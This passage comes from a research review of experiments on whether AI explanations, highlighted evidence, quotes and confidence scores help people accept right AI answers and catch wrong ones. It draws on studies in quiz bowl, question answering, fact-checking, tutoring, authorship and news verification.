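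An early guess from such an AI is usually wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a similar search-based guesser on 2,151 championship questions. It was right on 6% of them after the first sentence and on 54.5% after the whole question. Someone who always gave its guess after the first sentence would lose about four points per question on average. Since no opponent could beat the novices to an answer, they had no reason within the game to hurry. They may have wanted to finish the paid task quickly, but that applied equally when they had no aids.

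This is the clearest evidence in the study that aids can encourage over-reliance. Feng and Boyd-Graber plot when players answered for the AI's right and wrong guesses, but they do not report what share of each players accepted, so how often players caught errors is unknown.

### Thoreau and Copernicus

The answer to one question was Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*. The clues were that the essay's author had refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War, and that it later inspired Gandhi and Martin Luther King. The evidence was a passage about Thoreau's night in jail, with "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" marked in both the question and the passage. Eight of the twelve experts who answered were right. Three who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point of the question, while the earliest right answer without it came 72% of the way through.

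In the other example, the question described a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled *Ad Lectorem*. The AI correctly guessed Copernicus and showed as evidence a statement that the *Ad Lectorem* preface to his book "was not actually by him". Three experts who saw this rejected the guess and gave a different answer, all before the halfway point.

The passage strongly supports the guess, because a preface by Osiander is not by Copernicus. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the different wording and the confusing "not". The highlights marked "Ad Lectorem", "preface" and "book". These words showed that the two texts shared a subject, but not how their facts fit together. A player with a few seconds to decide had to work that out from the unmarked words.

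The AI was right in both examples, so neither shows an expert catching an error. The aids led experts to accept the right answer sooner in the Thoreau example, but did not persuade them to accept it in the Copernicus example.

### Was it agreement with a better player?

Accuracy may have risen simply because people agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were. Bansal and colleagues count this experiment among the cases of that kind described earlier. Feng and Boyd-Graber say that systems of this kind had defeated top trivia players, but they do not give their own system's accuracy on the 160 questions.

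Quiz bowl systems have had mixed results against strong human players. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, an early system beat Ken Jennings, a famous champion of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in 2015. Their system lost 145–345 to a team of strong players in 2016, and a redesigned one with a search-based guesser won narrowly, 260–215, in 2017. They also write that their best models, which answered about 60% of questions correctly once they had the full question, were well below the best players.

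An AI with such modest accuracy can win matches if it gives early answers to the questions it can get right and skips the rest. Separate software decided when to buzz in the live matches, but the person had to decide in the experiment, so the AI's wins are poor evidence that copying its guesses would have beaten an expert.

Novices very plausibly gained by agreeing with the AI, a better player than they were. In the 2022 study, which used a different guesser, unaided crowd workers did far worse than the AI playing alone, and explanations brought them up to roughly its level. The task itself also supports this explanation. A quiz bowl answer can be almost any subject with a Wikipedia page, so a novice who rejects a wrong guess will rarely know the right answer, and nearly all of a novice's gain has to come from accepting right guesses. Catching an error helps a novice mainly if they then wait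 for the AI to make a better guess, and the novices with aids waited less.

The expert result is harder to explain away. Experts often know the answer once they have rejected a wrong one, and the AI they used was probably no better than they were by the end of a question. They may have combined its recall of obscure facts with their own judgement, as the Thoreau example suggests. But the gain at a given point in a question could still come entirely from accepting right guesses sooner, and it is impossible to tell without knowing the AI's accuracy at each point.

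Feng and Boyd-Graber also warn that they cannot say how much of an improvement came from players using an aid, because they did not track where people looked. Random assignment allows a causal claim about showing an aid, but it does not establish whether a player who saw highlights used them to check the guess, find the important clue or read faster.

### Language models as teammates

Quiz bowl teams now have much stronger AI partners. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2026) describes two tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave its final answer. This procedure measures the AI's effect on answers more directly than the 2019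 design did.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI teammate picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while at least one AI teammate was right in only 77.6% of cases. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer (1.7%). They more often kept a wrong answer when an AI teammate had the right one (3.9%).

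The 1.7% over-reliance figure counts only teams that started with the right answer. In about half of all cases, teams had no answer or were unsure of theirs. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so they ended up with a wrong AI answer in about a quarter of them. Adopting the AI's answer was reasonable, since teams had nothing better to offer and lost no points for a wrong answer in this part of the game. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence of how well people spot AI errors on questions they cannot answer themselves.

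Skill at trivia did not make a team good at using AI. One strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice, while teams of middling skill struck the best balance. The weak team resembles the 2019 novices, and the strong team resembles the experts who rejected the answer "Copernicus".

Gor and colleagues examined which features of a written explanation went with people choosing it, though they did not test highlights. Quotations and words shared with the question were among the best predictors of what people chose. Whether the AI was right depended more on whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and was coherently reasoned. Highlights on matching words display the same kind of overlap that attracted people.

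Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both. In one round, one AI teammate gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the question, and switched to its answer, which was right. Gor and colleagues caution that these are correlations, since an AI that cites good evidence may also be answering easier questions.

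## Reading comprehension and fact-checking: highlighted evidence

For reviews and toxic comments, most highlights marked words that had influenced a model. When an AI answers a question from a passage, the interface can instead highlight evidence that a reader can use to check the answer. Good evidence is useful even if the model never relied on it, but words that influenced the model may be useless for checking.

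*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) gives an example in which an AI was asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, his son extended the title Khagan to him, and a remark in brackets adds that he also posthumously became the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The AI wrongly answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Attribution software highlighted "posthumously declared" and a few words just before it. Someone who looks only at these words sees nothing wrong. Highlighting the whole sentence would have included the right answer, Khagan.

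### Links between question and passage

In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) designed highlights that show why a passage supports an answer. Their example is the question of who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. The highlights mark the sentence that contains the answer, Hayao Miyazaki, and link its mention of the film to the one in the question. The reader then only has to judge whether "written and directed by Miyazaki" implies that Miyazaki wrote it.

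Such links could expose two kinds of mistake. In the same passage, Diana Wynne Jones is named as the author of the novel the film is based on. If a system answered "Diana Wynne Jones", the link would join "the film" in the question to "the novel" in the passage, and a reader could see that these are different things. The passage also names Toshio Suzuki as the film's producer. If a system answered "Toshio Suzuki", the link would be correct, but a reader could see that the passage credits him with producing the film, not writing it.

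Lamm and colleagues tested the idea on 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage and a proposed answer. Half of the answers were wrong guesses by a question-answering model of the time. The 354 untrained raters each judged about 41 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers told them that the system was wrong about half the time. Everyone saw the answer highlighted in the passage. One group also saw the sentence containing it highlighted, and another saw both that sentence and the linked phrases highlighted.

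| Highlighted in the passage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 90.4% | about 45% | 67.5% |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4% | 47.1% | 69.7% |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 90.6% | 49.7% | 70.2% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) The links helped people catch about five percentage points more of the errors, and the gain was slightly larger for mistakes about what a phrase referred to than for mistakes like the one about the producer. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between questions, the improvement on wrong answers was unlikely to be chance (p = .015). The evidence that highlighting the sentence alone helped was weaker (p = .08).

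In that model, the links also lowered the odds that raters accepted a right answer, by about as much as they lowered the odds for a wrong one (0.25 on the log-odds scale in both cases). By this estimate, the links made raters more sceptical of every answer but no better at telling right from wrong. The plain averages in the table are more favourable to the links, since acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The true effect is probably somewhere between making raters slightly better at telling right from wrong and making them slightly more cautious. Either would be the opposite of the result on beer reviews, where highlights made people accept more.

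Even with the links, raters missed half of the errors. Across the groups, they judged roughly 71% of the answers to be correct, although they knew that only about half were. The test also favoured the links, because people had made them by hand to imitate an ideal system. When Lamm and colleagues trained a model to produce links, given the right answer, 68% of its links matched the annotators' links, and it found 61% of the links the annotators had made. The model's links would often connect the wrong phrases, and nobody in the study judged answers with them.

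The study had no confidence-only baseline. The model's confidence would probably have misled raters, because the researchers took the correct answers from questions the model had been too unsure to answer and the wrong answers from questions it had answered.

### Highlights that show what influenced the model

Pafla and colleagues tested attributions on the same kind of task. They gave 136 online participants eight questions each, with passages of 125 to 175 words. Half of the answers shown were wrong, and participants did not know the proportion. Most of the answers came from BERT, a language model from 2018. In some conditions people had written the answers and explanations, but the researchers told all participants that an AI had produced them.

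The two automatic highlighting methods were Integrated Gradients, described earlier, and conservative layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the answer's score backwards through the network to the input words. The interface showed the 15 words with the highest scores, because people marked about that many when the researchers asked them to highlight their own reasons. The software and the people mostly chose different words. Their overlap was only 22% to 24% on the researchers' measure, even before the cut to 15 words.

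| Highlighted in the passage | Judgements correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| The answer only | 86 of 120 (72%) |
| Words that people had marked | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = .28), and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their groups of about 15 people were too small to detect the modest effects that explanations usually have. Four other groups judged a different set of questions with written explanations or none. People who saw ChatGPT's explanations were right 68% of the time and people who saw no explanations 73%, but again the groups did not differ significantly.

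Across the experiment, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and caught 52% of the wrong ones. The QED raters had similar rates, although the questions, models and highlights were all different. When people read a short passage with an AI's answer in view, they seem to accept about half of its wrong answers, largely regardless of what the interface highlights.

Participants rated human-made highlights 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlights from Integrated Gradients, and they judged answers faster with them. But they were less accurate with the human-made highlights, although the difference could be due to chance. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people read more carefully when the highlights were awkward and accepted the answer more readily when the highlights looked sensible.

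The same pattern appears across individuals. Among the 106 people who saw an explanation, those who trusted the AI more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.38), as were those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26) or more satisfying (−0.25). The study's design may explain much of this. People accepted nearly all the right answers, so their accuracy varied mainly with how many wrong ones they caught, and people who trusted an AI that was wrong half the time would tend to miss more errors. Participants also rated each explanation after judging the answer, so noticing that an answer was wrong could have led them to rate its explanation as less helpful. Still, designers cannot assume that the highlights users rate best are also the best for catching errors.

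### Evidence on a screen and read aloud

Spoken evidence cannot be highlighted. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), users accepted or rejected answers given by a voice assistant or a web page. The question-answering system, a leading one in 2020, searched Wikipedia for passages and picked a short answer from them. Its evidence was either the sentence containing the answer or the whole paragraph. In another spoken condition, the evidence was a one-sentence summary of the paragraph written by the researchers.

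Each condition had 75 crowd workers, who judged 40 questions on which the system was right half the time. They gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer. A worker who accepted every answer would therefore earn no bonus on average.

In the spoken conditions, all three kinds of evidence beat a version that gave only the answer and a calibrated confidence score, and the single sentence worked best. On a screen, the paragraph worked better than the sentence, and significantly better than the same paragraph read aloud (p < .01). The researchers attribute the reversal to the fact that readers can skip through a paragraph and go back to the part that matters, while listeners have to follow 30 to 40 seconds of speech at the speaker's pace.

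Although accuracy rose overall, the sentence and the written summary also frequently misled people into accepting wrong answers. A sentence that contains the proposed answer tends to sound like support for it, and readers don't see the surrounding sentences, which might show that the sentence is about a different person or year.

Two features of the design make the evidence look more helpful than it is. The researchers removed questions that the system answered correctly but with a passage that did not justify the answer. Such passages occur in ordinary use and would lead people to reject correct answers. The experiment also tested confidence scores alone only in speech, so it could not show whether evidence on a screen helps more than a confidence score on a screen, the most important comparison for highlights.

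### Coloured facts in language-model answers

The systems above extracted a short answer from a passage, but newer language models write out their reasoning, so the reader has to check several steps. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then write its solution with matching tags wherever it uses one of them. The interface turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace each coloured number or phrase in the solution back to the question.

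The examples in the prompt highlight a phrase in the question as a key fact if the question would be unanswerable without it. The model chooses the highlights for new questions by imitating these examples, so the highlights are the model's own account of what it used. No separate method measures whether those words influenced the answer.

Across five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the tags raised the models' own accuracy by an average of two to three points on most kinds of task, and by 11 points on puzzles and mathematics problems with an added condition that is easy to overlook. One such problem was to find the maximum of an expression whose variables all had fixed values. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the model ignored the fixed values, but with tags it used them and got the answer right.

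The coloured highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 seconds to 47, and helped people under time pressure recognise right answers. But when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. The beer reviews showed the same pattern, though here the highlights are meant to let readers trace each fact to its source.

Suppose that in a maths question, apples cost £2 each, every third apple is free, and someone takes 12. The model answers that 12 × £2 = £24, with "12" and "£2" in the same colours as in the question. Both facts are accurate, but the right answer is £16 because four of the apples are free. If the model highlighted the free-apple offer in the question, a reader who looked for colours missing from the answer would find the error. If it didn't, the highlights don't help. Either way, matching the colours confirms that the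 model copied the facts correctly, which is seldom the part of a calculation that needs checking.

Because the same method makes the model more accurate, people could accept fewer errors overall even if they accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers. Suppose the tags raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 82.5%, so that wrong answers fall from 20 in 100 to 17.5. If people accepted half of the wrong answers before, 10 errors in every 100 answers got past them. With the tags, the share they accept could rise to 57% before more errors got through. These figures are invented apart from the size of the gain, but they show that a team would need to measure both the model's accuracy and how often people accept its wrong answers. The team could also keep the tags for the model and not show users the colours.

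### Quotes without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of evidence. Participants judged whether single sentences were accurate, taken from answers Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had decided the true label of each of the 1,918 sentences by majority vote.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied quotes, explained what the quotes implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence. The final verdict was the most common one among the correctly formatted runs, and the confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with it. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for untrained people working alone.

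With a gap this wide, people can add little, so Jain and colleagues concentrated on the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, and people working alone did better. Ten groups of about 72 people judged these sentences, along with others on which the AI was somewhat more confident. The groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and everyone could also search the web.

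In the evidence condition, a blue box above the sentence contained a numbered list of quotes, usually a couple of sentences long, with links to their sources. Software checked that the quotes were verbatim. Below them, people could open the AI's search queries and the results. The box included a warning that its contents could be misleading, but no verdict, reasoning or confidence score. The researchers don't describe any highlighting of words in the quotes or the sentence. Choosing a quote from a web page is a kind of highlighting, but the experiment doesn't show what colouring words would have added.

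| On the screen | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) The quotes made people significantly more accurate on sentences that the AI had judged correctly (p = .009) and made no significant difference on sentences it had judged incorrectly. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy further where the AI was right and lowered it sharply where the AI was wrong (p < .001). The two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small, non-significant gain in overall accuracy.

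When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its verdict were not significantly less accurate than people working alone. People who also saw a confidence score were significantly less accurate than those working alone (p = .042), even though the score was low on all 280 sentences and fairly well calibrated. Showing two opposing outputs side by side, one supporting "accurate" and the other "inaccurate", did not cause over-reliance, but it didn't help people either.

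Showing the search results without the selected quotes made little difference (68.7% overall), so the useful part of the AI's work was picking out the few sentences relevant to the claim. Highlights are meant to do this, and here it worked when the interface left readers to draw their own conclusions.

Jain and colleagues say the quotes avoid the usual trade-off because they helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The claim that they helped is well supported, but the claim that they did no harm rests on a non-significant difference. Judging by the uncertainty the researchers report for similar comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a true loss of about five points to a true gain of about ten.

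It is also unclear how much the second half tests. People in this condition never saw a verdict, so they had no wrong answer to accept. When the AI's verdict was wrong, its quotes may still have been accurate and relevant, and the mistake may have come in the reasoning that followed. The researchers acknowledge this. A harder test would use only sentences whose quotes were misleading because the AI had found a poor source or missed a better one.

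When the AI decided the sentences on which it was confident and a majority vote of people with quotes decided the other 280, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%. With votes from people working alone, it was 89.3%. Both beat the AI alone, so this is complementary performance with an AI that was much more accurate than its users. Some of the extra two points may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part in the round that supplied the votes with quotes. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

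### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people accept wrong answers they could have checked because they weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the benefit, and often sensibly decide against it. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice. On this account, explanations fail in many experiments because reading them takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, and they should work when they make checking much easier.

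The idea fits in one line. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, q the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer, g the gain from catching it and k the cost of the effort. Checking pays if

(1 − a)·q·g > k

In the review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a was 0.84 and g was five cents, so a perfect check was worth only 0.8 cents per review, excluding bonuses. Participants earned roughly a quarter of a cent per second, which made a perfect check worth about three extra seconds of their time. In the study of spoken and visual evidence, a was 0.5 and g was 15 cents, so a perfect check was worth 7.5 cents, about nine times as much. This may partly explain why evidence helped more in that study than highlights did on reviews.

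The account also explains why the best evidence differed between speech and screen. A paragraph is more likely than a sentence to expose an error, which raises q. It takes only a glance on a screen but half a minute when read aloud, and the extra k then outweighs the gain.

Fok's theory of verifiability, described earlier, emphasises q, because even an explanation that is easy to read won't help if it cannot show whether the answer is right. Colouring the facts in language-model solutions made checking a quarter faster, which should have helped people catch more errors, but they were fooled more often. The colours made it easier to confirm that the facts came from the question, and people apparently took this for a check of the answer. Highlights can also make an answer easier to accept, an effect that neither the effort of checking nor verifiability captures on its own.

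The fact-checking results fit the idea that evidence helps by making answers verifiable better than the idea that it helps by making checking faster. People checked better with quotes, but all forms of help slowed them down, and quotes were among the slowest, possibly because people followed the links. However, the quotes accompanied claims that a source can settle, such as how much vitamin C strawberries contain, and there is no such source for classifying a mixed review.

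If people over-rely on AI because checking it takes effort, paying them for accuracy should reduce over-reliance, as it did in the maze studies. Jain and colleagues tested this by offering some people a bonus worth a full hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Without AI help, people offered the bonus did better than those who weren't on the sentences the AI had misjudged (67.1% against 61.4%, p = .049), so they seem to have tried harder. But among people offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who had no help. Extra effort did not protect them from a fluent argument for the wrong verdict. The bonus may also have seemed out of reach, since average accuracy on the hardest sentences was well below 80%.

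The benefit of evidence should also shrink as people become able to find it themselves. In a later round, with the same pool of people and more practice, accuracy without help on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and the quotes no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including the verdict and its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than people who saw only the sentence (p = .004).

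## Other text tasks and pooled analyses

Researchers have also tested AI help on judging tutors' praise, identifying authors, spotting false news and guessing occupations from biographies. Two of these studies, on praise and on news, separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of the highlights. In both, the answer changed people's decisions a lot and the highlights added little.

### Judging a tutor's praise

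Tutors learn that effective praise names something specific a student did and credits effort over talent, so "good job" alone isn't enough. For *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues collected 216 replies that tutors had written to a student in a simulated maths lesson. Two senior tutors labelled each reply as effective praise or not, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. A 2023 version of GPT-4 matched these labels 88% of the time.

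The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judged 20 replies in each of five interfaces. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%, so four labels in each set of 20 were wrong. They made the first five labels in each set correct so that early mistakes would not discourage people.

The figures below are averages of the paper's separate results for the two groups. In the first row, "accepted" means a person's own judgement matched the label the AI would have given.

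| On the screen | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 76% | 53% | 70.5% |
| AI's label | 83% | 71% | 72.3% |
| Label and highlights | 85% | 72% | 73.5% |
| Label and written reasoning | 86% | 77% | 73.7% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 88% | 78% | 74.9% |

The bare label raised acceptance of wrong answers by 18 points. Adding written reasoning raised it by another six points on average (F(1,94) = 8.81, p = .004) and raised acceptance of right answers by three (F(1,94) = 8.71, p = .004). Inline highlights raised acceptance of wrong answers by one point on average, which was not significant (F(1,94) = 0.49, p = .482), and had no significant effect on acceptance of right answers (p = .134). The one-point difference and its F value imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +4 points. So if these highlights did raise over-reliance,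 the increase was probably smaller than the rough estimates for beer reviews.

A weakness of the test, though, is that when GPT-4 was wrong, people may usually have seen no highlights supporting its answer. GPT-4 highlighted the parts of a reply that it counted as effective praise, whichever label it gave. Three of the four wrong labels in each set called good praise ineffective, and in those cases GPT-4 presumably had little to highlight.

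Highlights also slowed people down here. The tutors took about 6 seconds per reply with the label alone and 11 with highlights, and the Prolific participants took 7 and 13. This is the opposite of what happened with Snapchat's moderators, perhaps because a tutor's reply is quick to read even without highlights.

Tutors accepted fewer of the AI's answers than the other participants did. With highlights, tutors accepted 65% of the wrong labels and 80% of the right ones, while the others accepted 79% and 90%. Chen, Li and colleagues describe this as experts relying too little on the AI. But without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the others (69.6% against 71.4%). The replies that the AI got wrong were also harder for people, who misjudged 53% of them without AI, compared with 24% of the replies that the AI got right.

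### Who wrote this post?

In the experiment in *Who's the Author?* (Bao, Baumler and colleagues, 2025), 95 people each judged ten short anonymous posts. They read each post alongside one writing sample from each of two candidates, chose the more likely author, then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. The AI, built on the open-weight language model Qwen2.5-14B, was right on five of the ten posts.

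People saw the AI's choice alone, with style notes, with rewrites, or with both. The notes described similarities in traits such as punctuation and tone. The rewrites showed the post as each candidate might have written it, on the theory that the true author's version would need the fewest changes. Like highlights, the notes point to the features behind an answer, but they use sentences instead of colour.

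| Shown with the AI's choice | AI right: wrong first answer corrected | AI wrong: right first answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Style notes | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| Notes and rewrites | 15.7% | 32.2% |

(Each figure is a share of all the decisions on which the AI was right, or wrong. The paper's wording suggests smaller totals, but its formulas and its numbers fit these.)

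The last column is close to an error-catching rate, except that it leaves out people who first agreed with the AI's wrong choice and then abandoned it. By this measure, people who saw both explanations caught about a third of the errors, while people who saw none caught nearly half. On the posts the AI got wrong, the group with both explanations became significantly less accurate after seeing the advice (t = −4.23, p = .0003). No type of explanation raised overall accuracy.

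Bao and colleagues consider rewrites promising because the group that saw them resisted wrong advice best. But each group had about 24 people, and each person saw five AI errors. The rewrite group therefore beat the group with no explanation by nine decisions out of about 120, which could easily be chance. The difference also depends on how many people in each group started with the right answer.

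Seeing two explanations may have misled people more than seeing one because the two always agreed. The researchers asked the AI to choose an author once from the notes and once from the rewrites, and kept only posts on which both choices matched. The explanations looked like two independent reasons for the same answer, but both came from language models that could easily make the same mistake. People who saw both also reported the largest drop in mental burden and time pressure. In every group, confidence rose after the advice, whether the AI was right or wrong.

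### True and false news

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, simulated an AI that rated how truthful news items were. This let them choose its errors and write its explanations. The 433 participants (406 crowd workers and 27 journalists) judged eight items, first alone and then with the AI's rating, which was wrong for two items.

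One group saw only the rating. A second group also saw a readability grade and hand-made highlights, with yellow marking statements relevant to an item's credibility and cyan marking emotional language. A third group saw a short written explanation like those on fact-checking websites.

Across all three versions, the AI raised crowd workers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%. Journalists' accuracy hardly changed (88% and 89%). With written explanations, crowd workers were nearly as accurate as the journalists, but in the group with highlights the journalists were still significantly more accurate (p = .02). This is weak evidence about highlights, because the gap was also nearly significant with the rating alone (p = .06) and each version had only eight to ten journalists.

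Both kinds of explanation made crowd workers trust the AI more. Crowd workers and journalists both agreed with the AI less on the two items it misrated than on the others, but on those two the crowd workers agreed with it much more than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations can lead crowd workers to trust the AI blindly. The researchers chose clear cases for the wrong ratings to make them easier to notice, and more people would probably have missed subtler errors. Still, two errors per person are little evidence for a claim about any one type of explanation.

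*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, has a better design for isolating highlights. In it, 70 people judged 25 short news items as true or fake, before and after seeing advice from a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect fake news. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its uncalibrated score, much like a confidence-only baseline. Yao chose the items so that the model was wrong on ten of the 25.

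| On the screen | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 73.4% |
| Answer and score | 91.4% | 60.7% | 70.6% |
| The same, with SHAP highlights | 91.0% | 61.4% | 70.0% |
| Highlights revealed three at a time | 94.3% | 58.6% | 73.1% |
| The same, with a warning | 87.6% | 52.1% | 71.7% |

People accepted 85 of 140 wrong AI answers without highlights and 86 of 140 with them. Before seeing any advice, they had given the same wrong answer as the AI about 29% of the time, so the advice roughly doubled that rate even without highlights. The data are compatible with a moderate effect of highlights in either direction (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.72 to 1.50). People's confidence rose more with highlights, by 8.1 points on a 100-point scale compared with 5.1 without them, but their accuracy was no better.

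In the fourth interface, people clicked a button to reveal the highlights, strongest first. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 22% of cases, compared with 33% when all the highlights appeared at once. The difference was inconclusive, and any benefit may come from the delay, since clicking kept people on the advice screen for a median of 7.8 seconds instead of 4.0. The last interface added a warning that the model could fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. People then accepted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, but these differences could also be due to chance.

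Yao recruited through personal networks and online forums, and most participants were young and university-educated. Still, the highlights result matches other work. According to the thesis, a 2024 study by Chaleshtori and colleagues on legal claims found that neither highlights nor influential training examples consistently improved decisions compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

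### Occupations from biographies

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 participants to think aloud while they worked. Thirteen guessed whether online biographies belonged to a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor, and the other 13 predicted incomes from tables of personal data. The AI was a random forest, an older type of model that combines many decision trees. It classified 75.4% of unseen biographies correctly, but the researchers chose 16 for each person, including six it had misclassified.

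People first judged all 16 biographies on their own. They then saw the biographies again with the AI's answers, half with LIME highlights and half with the two most similar biographies from the training data and their true occupations. Red highlights marked words that supported the AI's answer, and blue highlights marked words that pointed to other occupations.

Across the two tasks, feature-based explanations (highlights, for the biographies) increased over-reliance and did not make people more accurate than they were alone. Examples of similar cases reduced over-reliance, and people who saw them did better than either they or the AI did alone. Copying the label of the nearest biography would have been right only 60% of the time, so people must have reasoned about the examples. The study supports preferring examples to highlights, but it did not test the AI's answer without an explanation,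 so it can't show whether highlights did more harm than the answer alone. Each person also saw only three wrong answers per type of explanation.

Participants' comments suggest how highlights may lead people to read less. One said the interface made them "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more, and another complained that highlights made them "think less" even when they marked uninformative words. Similar biographies appeared below the text, so people could form their own view first.

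Highlights could also lead a reader to dismiss a doubt. One participant saw the AI answer "professor" with medical words highlighted, decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the answer. But the same participant caught a problem in a biography that mentioned an "adjunct clinical lecturer". The AI had picked up "university" but not "adjunct", a word the participant took as a sign that the person was not a professor. Chen, Liao and colleagues found three ways that people came to override the AI: knowing which words should matter (as in this case), having a strong view of the right answer, and having a sense of where AI systems tend to fail.

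Distrusting the highlighted words does not always help people find errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022), people predicted occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. According to a University of Texas article by Omar Gallaga, they rejected its recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job, because they suspected gender bias. Those rejections were no more accurate than the others. The researchers conclude that such explanations change how fair the AI seems, which is related to how often people follow it, but do not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A model that relies on gendered words may be objectionable and still give the right answer in a particular case.

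### What the pooled analyses measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which helps when individual studies are small, as several of these are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis here, covering over 100 experiments and over 300 effect sizes. It compares people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone.

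On average the combination did worse, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples. In the tutoring study, people's accuracy had a spread of about 10 points, so a g of −0.23 there would be a loss of a little over two points.

Human-AI combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. The losses fit the hotel-review studies and the tutoring study, where the team never reached the AI's 80%. The gains fit the text experiments less well. People were more accurate than the AI in the thesis on news and in the study of toxic Wikipedia comments, but in both their accuracy fell slightly, if it changed at all, when they saw its answers. Both studies had deliberately included many cases the AI got wrong. The g of −0.23 also pools very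 different tasks and systems, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate for text, let alone for highlights.

According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations in decision-making, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) analysed 44 studies from nine papers and found explanations more effective with text than with tables of data. Studies from the same paper often share a task, a model and a pool of participants, so the 44 studies may amount to far fewer independent results. One possible reason explanations helped more with text is that in some of the best-known text tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI is far better than people, who can improve simply by agreeing with it more often.

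*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment on two real datasets in which an AI's prediction made people more accurate and an added explanation made no significant difference. Comparing the explanation group only with unaided people would have wrongly credited the explanation with the gain. A meta-analysis that makes this comparison repeats the mistake in every study it includes, so adding more studies does not correct it.

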